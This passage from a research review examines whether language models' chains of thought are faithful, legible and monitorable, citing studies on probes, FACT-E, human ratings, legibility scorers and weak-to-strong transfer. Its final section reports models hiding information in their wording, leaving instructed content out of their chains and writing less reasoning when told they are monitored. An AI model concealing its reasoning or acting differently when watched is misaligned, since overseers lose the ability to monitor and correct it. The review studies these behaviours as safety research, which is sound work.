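### Chains that the model needs

These experiments don't show that chains are always unfaithful. Hints are an unusual test, because a model can copy a suggested answer without reasoning. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. If it can't reach the answer without them, the chain must contain at least some of the reasoning that produced the answer.

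Du and colleagues cite two 2025 reports for this view, one by Emmons, Jenner and colleagues and one from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Both found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by comparing the answer a model seems to have reached at each point with what its text reveals. They stopped chains at many points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. A probe, a small trained predictor, used the model's internal activations. Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named an answer only if the text seemed to settle on one.

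The researchers compared how quickly these predictions improved as the chain went on. If the probe is accurate from the start and the monitor becomes accurate only later, the model is writing out reasoning for an answer it has already reached, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. The table shows the average difference between the two rates of improvement, where 0 means that the probe and the monitor improved at the same rate.

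| Model | MMLU-Redux, mostly recall | GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the recall questions, both models' internal states often indicated their answer long before their text did. On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal state became better predictors of its answer at almost the same rate, while GPT-OSS still showed a sizeable gap between the two. Forced answering gave the same pattern.

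The monitor had instructions not to guess until the model committed to an answer, so an ordinary chain that saves its conclusion for the end would look somewhat performative. The probe stayed ahead of the monitor on the hard questions too, but its lead hardly changed, so a gap of 0.012 doesn't mean that the text revealed everything.

The same experiment gives some support for taking "Wait" as a sign of real doubt. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the model's leaning. But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results when they checked whether the shift came at the same point as the backtracking. A reader could reasonably infer that the model was unsure about the question, but not that it changed its mind at the sentence where it backtracked.

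The effect of difficulty fits Du and colleagues' finding that responses to easy maths problems less often contained a consequential step. They argue that larger models, and models with thinking mode on, do better mainly because they have effectively solved more problems before the first step. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely at every point to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%.

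That conclusion is too strong. The method lets the model keep reasoning after each cut, so a high chance at the first step may only mean that the model reliably reaches the answer through later reasoning. Forcing the model to answer immediately gives better evidence of what it can do without more text, because it stops the reasoning.

The model and the type of task matter as well as difficulty. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often written steps were necessary for the answer. On grade-school maths, the figure was 91% to 93% for DeepSeek-R1 but 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still answered 92% of the problems correctly. DeepSeek-R1's figure fell to 40% when the task was to judge whether a film review was positive. Its high figure for easy maths is compatible with the low advantages that Du and colleagues found, because a necessary step can have almost no advantage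 if the model was certain to write it anyway.

A problem's difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that on the recall questions, probes could predict the final answer earlier in the chain for larger models than for smaller ones. A large model may immediately know the answer to a question that a small model has to work through in writing, so a chain of the same quality could be faithful if the small model wrote it and performative if the large model did.

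Researchers who study human ratings often use grade-school maths, as Lim, Schröppel and Levy all did, because readers can follow it. But capable models are least likely to need their written steps on easy problems. Harder problems would give more faithful chains, but fewer people could judge them.

Even when a model needs its chain to reach an answer, readers may not see all the information in it. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can hide information in the wording of a chain. A person could find such a chain perfectly clear and still miss how it helped the model produce the answer.

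### Selecting chains with planted errors

If neither confidence nor readable text shows that a chain is sound, a system could try to test the links between its steps. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method chooses among whole chains, each produced in a single run rather than merged from several.

FACT-E splits a chain after one of its steps and has the model write a second ending that contains a planted error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. The model then compares the two endings. Because it wrote both, it can't rely on differences in style. FACT-E repeats this at other points and with other errors. The chain's faithfulness score, F, is the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the original ending.

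In one problem, a right-angled triangle has sin D = 0.7, and the side opposite angle D is 7 long. The original chain calculates the hypotenuse as 7/0.7 = 10, then uses Pythagoras' theorem to get √(100 − 49) = √51 for the remaining side. The version with a planted error treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and gives its length as 10. Both chains read smoothly, but only the original follows from the definition of sine.

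The method still uses confidence. It asks the model several times whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and averages the probability the model gives to "yes", counting any "no" as zero. This gives a second score, C. The final score is the product:

score = F × C

If the original ending wins 90% of its comparisons and C is 0.95, the chain scores 0.855. A chain that the model never rates as correct scores 0, however well its steps connect.

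Sun, Zuo and colleagues compared FACT-E with self-consistency on three sets of questions and four models. The full version of FACT-E was more accurate in eight of the twelve comparisons, less accurate in three and equal in one. Its average gain was about 0.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 82.8% to 86.6%, was for GPT-4o-mini on competition maths. On grade-school maths, GPT-3.5 was 3.6 points less accurate with FACT-E than with self-consistency.

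A version that tests only three randomly chosen points in each chain did slightly better. It beat self-consistency in ten comparisons and gained about 1.2 points on average. If finding weak links mainly explained the improvement, testing every link should have helped more. The main comparison doesn't include F or C alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the planted errors and how much from the model's confidence.

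In FACT-E, "faithfulness" means that each step is correct and follows from the ones before it, which is close to what Lee and Hockenmaier found the word usually means. A chain can meet this definition without reflecting how the model got its answer. If a model had memorised the answer to the baker's problem, its long chain would still beat versions with planted errors and could get a high score. FACT-E changes the text and gets a verdict from the model, but it doesn't test whether the original answer depended on the chain.

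The FACT-E paper states that the research involved no human participants, so no people rated the chains that FACT-E selected. One example suggests that readers might find them more concise. Two chains correctly explained why 1 raised to an enormous power is 1, but one also mentioned that any number to the power of 0 is 1, which is true but irrelevant. FACT-E gave that chain a score of only 0.596. A reader might also mark it down for the digression, or might not mind one extra fact in a short, correct explanation.

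## Legibility of chains in training and in use

Path selection can only choose among the chains a model writes, and training shapes how readable those chains are. Developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct answers. They also use strong models' chains to train smaller models, and chains that work well for this can be hard for a person to follow.

### The best teaching text was the hardest to read

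Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on several kinds of reasoning trace and had 100 people rate the traces. Each question came with some facts about a person and asked which of them held at the same time as another, such as which club a player belonged to while he had some other job. The team's earlier account, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), describes the four kinds of trace that people rated:

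- raw chains from DeepSeek R1
- summaries of those chains in under 100 words, by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards, given the chain and the answer
- chains that a program built by picking out the relevant facts, which made them correct by construction

The researchers trained four models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The raw R1 chains produced the highest accuracy in all of them except Qwen3-8B. The program-built chains produced lower accuracy than the summaries and explanations did.

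Each person saw five examples of one kind of trace and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements. At the end, they rated how demanding and frustrating the task had been, also from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Raw R1 chain | Summary | Explanation | Program-built chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
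| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The first statement is close to clarity and the second to coherence. Raw R1 chains came last on both, by at least 0.8 points. Overall they averaged 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for workload. (The 2025 paper labels its figures medians, but the median of 25 whole-number answers can't be 4.65.)

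The gaps in the interpretability ratings are large and statistically significant, but the workload results contain an error. The published test of mental demand implies that a randomly chosen reader of raw chains reports more demand than a randomly chosen reader of summaries about 62% of the time, counting ties as half. The reported averages on a five-point scale, 4.65 for raw chains and 2.87 for summaries, would require that figure to be at least 68%. Either the averages or the test must be wrong. The tests of effort and frustration still favour summaries, so raw chains probably are more mentally demanding.

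R1's chains are long and the summaries were short, so the ratings fit the idea that length makes a chain less clear. But the four kinds of chain also differed in content and in who or what wrote them. Fernandes and colleagues used LSAT problems, which take several steps of argument, and people rated full traces slightly above summaries for matching the answer. The questions here needed only one or two facts, so most of a long chain was probably unnecessary.

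In the 2026 paper, Bhambri and colleagues also trained models on chains with correct or deliberately incorrect steps, always followed by the right answer. They checked every step the trained models wrote. Correct chains led to correct solutions on only 28% of the test problems. If that is a share of all the problems, it could be low partly because the models seldom wrote a fully correct chain. More tellingly, training on incorrect chains did not necessarily reduce accuracy, so a chain can be useful for training even if its steps are wrong.

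Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should separately design the text used to train a model and the text shown to users. That seems sensible, though the evidence comes from small models and easy questions. Larger models working on longer problems may depend more on writing correct steps.

### Why rewards for right answers don't protect readability

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes many chains for a problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the chains that ended correctly more likely:

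reward = 1 if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong

All three chains for the baker's problem earn a reward of 1, including the one with two errors that cancel out. If repeating a check raises the model's success rate from 90% to 92%, training will encourage the repetition, even if readers consider it padding. If the model can multiply 7 by 12 without writing it down, leaving out that step does not lower the reward.

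Models first learn from human writing, so their chains often stay readable anyway, but this reward does nothing to keep them readable. Adding a length penalty might make chains more concise but less coherent. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* argues that extreme compression leaves only the steps that the model can't work out internally and removes others that a weaker reader may need.

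Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models directly for legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In their game, a strong model called the prover writes solutions, and a weaker model called the verifier learns to reject misleading ones. A solution is legible here if a weak checker can determine whether it is sound, a stricter test than whether the sentences are easy to read.

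Requiring this kind of legibility can reduce accuracy because it discourages a model from using correct solutions that a weak verifier can't follow. On hard problems, those may be the only correct solutions the model can find.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a newer method that needs no verifier. It adds a training stage that rewards a chain for being informative about the model's output, measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing the chain reduces uncertainty about the output. They tried it on three models whose chains had become less useful to monitors, for example because earlier training had compressed them, and the chains improved in all three. The reward doesn't guarantee that people can read the chains, since a chain in a private code could identify the answer perfectly and still be gibberish to them.

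### Scoring legibility and coverage

Developers can't recruit 100 readers for every version of a model. Emmons and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt for a language model to score chains. Besides the 0-to-4 scale for legibility, the prompt has one for coverage, or whether the chain contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the model's answer. A chain with none of the necessary steps gets 0, one that lacks several important steps gets 2, and a complete one gets 4.

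The prompt includes worked examples for a question in English about the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

| Chain | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through to √25 = 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the same argument in German | 0 | 4 |
| Shows all the arithmetic but never mentions the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must compute √25 = 5 | 4 | 2 |

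The baker's short chain, "84 − 60 = 24", resembles the last row. It would get a 4 for legibility and perhaps a 2 for coverage, so coverage is closer than legibility to what readers mean by coherence.

Emmons and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score chains from five models on hard science, maths and puzzle questions, then converted the average scores to percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
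|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain scored below 2 for legibility. Chains that lost marks usually did so because they were repetitive or convoluted, or because R1 had switched to Chinese. The faults in coverage were more varied. Some Qwen3 chains seemed to hide a guess at a crucial step, and some GPT-OSS chains never supported the final answer. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer lowered Qwen3's legibility to 93.6% but changed the other models' scores less.

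The scores are this high partly because the researchers included only correctly solved problems, since a model that fails can become confused and write a worse chain. They also didn't penalise wordiness, so a chain could get full marks for legibility and a 1 for conciseness. Because nearly every chain scored close to the maximum, a developer can use the scores to notice that a new model has started writing gibberish, but they are little help in choosing between two ordinary chains.

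The checks on the scorer suit that purpose. Emmons and colleagues first wrote damaged versions of one chemistry solution and adjusted the scorer's prompt until the scores matched their expectations. They then altered a larger set of real chains by encoding them, rewriting them in an invented language or deleting steps. Garbling the text lowered legibility to between 0% and 50%, and deleting steps lowered coverage. They didn't compare the scores with ratings from a separate group of readers. They advise against using the scores as a training reward, since a model could learn to raise them without becoming easier to monitor.

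### Can a weaker model use the chain?

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* combines measures of efficiency with a test of whether a chain helps a less capable model. The efficiency measures are length, redundancy and backtracking. Redundancy is the share of steps whose similarity to an earlier step is above 0.85. Backtracking is the number of steps that reverse or abandon an approach, as counted by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

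The test of usefulness, called transfer utility, works like this:

1. A strong model solves a problem and writes a chain.
2. A weak model receives the problem and the beginning of the chain, and continues from there.
3. The researchers repeat this with longer and longer beginnings, and record whether the weak model gets the right answer each time.
4. The chain's score is the share of those attempts that succeed.

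If the weak model fails with the first quarter of a chain but succeeds with half, three quarters and all of it, the chain scores 0.75. The real test uses up to 50 points along the chain. A second score measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread along the chains. This score is low if the first successes cluster at one point, which would happen if the strong model always gave the answer in its first step or always left the crucial step until the end.

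The researchers collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and LSAT questions. Their two weak models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. These are the results for half of the strong models, with ranks out of 12.

| Model | Accuracy | Shortest chains | Least redundant | Most useful to weak models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4th | 1st | 11th |
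| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10th | 11th | 1st |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11th | 8th | 3rd |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2nd | 4th | 12th |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12th | 7th | 2nd |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1st | 3rd | 7th |

Longer chains tended to help weak models more. The paper reports a correlation of 0.68 between length and usefulness. OpenReasoning-32B's chains were the second most useful and averaged 5,716 tokens, over eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B's. So a developer who took short chains as a sign of legibility would tend to choose models whose chains helped weaker models less.

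The ranking for usefulness stayed broadly the same after the researchers adjusted for length (correlation 0.73 with the original), so length doesn't fully explain it. The ranking also held when they used only the part of each chain before the correct answer first appeared, so the weak models weren't simply copying the answer.

The paper also concludes that more accurate models write less useful chains, based on a correlation of −0.39. This conclusion is much less secure, because a separate calculation from the 12 models' overall ranks gives only −0.17, which could easily be chance, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranks near the top for accuracy and first for usefulness. The published margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, is also far too narrow to show how much the correlation might change with a different set of models.

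Usefulness did predict how well weak models could check a chain, at least in maths. The researchers inserted wrong answers into chains and asked a weak model to judge whether each chain was correct. When the chains came from a model that ranked high for usefulness, a larger share of those the weak model flagged as wrong were actually wrong (correlation 0.90 across models). On the science questions, a similar correlation of 0.77 disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. A weak model can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but a detailed chain doesn't help it check whether a claim about chemistry is true.

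Common training signals don't reward this kind of usefulness. On problems that all 12 strong models had solved, usefulness had almost no correlation with the scores from two reward models, which rate responses in line with recorded preferences, or with those from a process reward model.

### Three verdicts on the same model's chains

People helped check parts of the weak-to-strong measure, such as the backtracking labels. But the comparison with human readers was left to future work, so neither this measure nor the legibility and coverage scores has been shown to be linked to readers' ratings.

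People, an automatic scorer and weaker models have all been used to assess DeepSeek R1's chains, with differing results. The scorer gave the chains 99% of full marks for legibility, and they ranked third of 12 for usefulness to weaker models. But people found them exhausting and rated them 3.46 out of 5 for whether each step could be followed, which is about 62% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top.

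These results are compatible, because the tasks differed and the scorer was told not to penalise long-windedness. Repetition may help a small model that would lose track of a fact mentioned only once, but bore a person who remembers it. If that is right, a machine-computed measure of legibility could favour the chains that people would rate lowest for conciseness.

### More of the reasoning goes unwritten

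Every measure so far needs a written chain, and the strongest models of late 2026 can do more without one than earlier models could. The outlook was better in December 2025, when OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect particular behaviour, such as an attempt to cause harm, from what a model writes or does. It depends on legibility and on whether the text contains the relevant reasoning.

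OpenAI's documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that this was not intentional.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

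One of AISI's tests measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty measured by how long a strong competition student would need. Earlier models solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes, and Astra solved ones that would take about 40, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Both times are estimates, but a separate test points the same way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated how long a task must take a human for Astra's success rate without written reasoning to be 50%. The length was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

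AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their chains. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the test used explicit instructions, it doesn't show how often models omit things unprompted. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents also wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. In either case, the remaining text could be perfectly clear, and a rater couldn't tell that something was missing.

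In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) trace these changes to how OpenAI builds its models. Models that predict ordinary text better after their initial training can work out more without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

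draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. This makes the trend hard to avoid, because predicting text well is the main goal of a model's initial training. A developer would have to give up some general ability, or find another way to keep the reasoning visible. OpenAI's 2025 work suggests one option, which is to run a smaller model for longer. It can match a larger model that reasons only briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

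The text that raters see therefore covers a shrinking share of the reasoning. Nobody has measured that share, and models still need to write out their reasoning on long enough problems. But most of the problems in rating studies, such as grade-school maths and LSAT questions, take a person a few minutes at most. A model like Astra could probably solve many of them without writing out any steps. Raters might still give its chain a 5 for clarity, but Du and colleagues found with much smaller models that readable text is a poor guide to which steps mattered.

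To be fairly sure that Astra needed its chain, researchers would have to use problems that take a strong student well over 40 minutes, and few raters could follow the solutions. Studying older or smaller models is easier, but their chains may not resemble those of the models that people use.

Path selection has the same difficulty. Suppose a model works out 24 internally and then writes eight different chains for the baker's problem. A system could pick the clearest chain, and readers might well prefer it, but the system would be choosing between eight accounts of one internal calculation. The chains' lengths would be a poor measure of how much work that calculation took. The probability of the answer could still be informative, but it would be the same kind of number if the model had written no chain.
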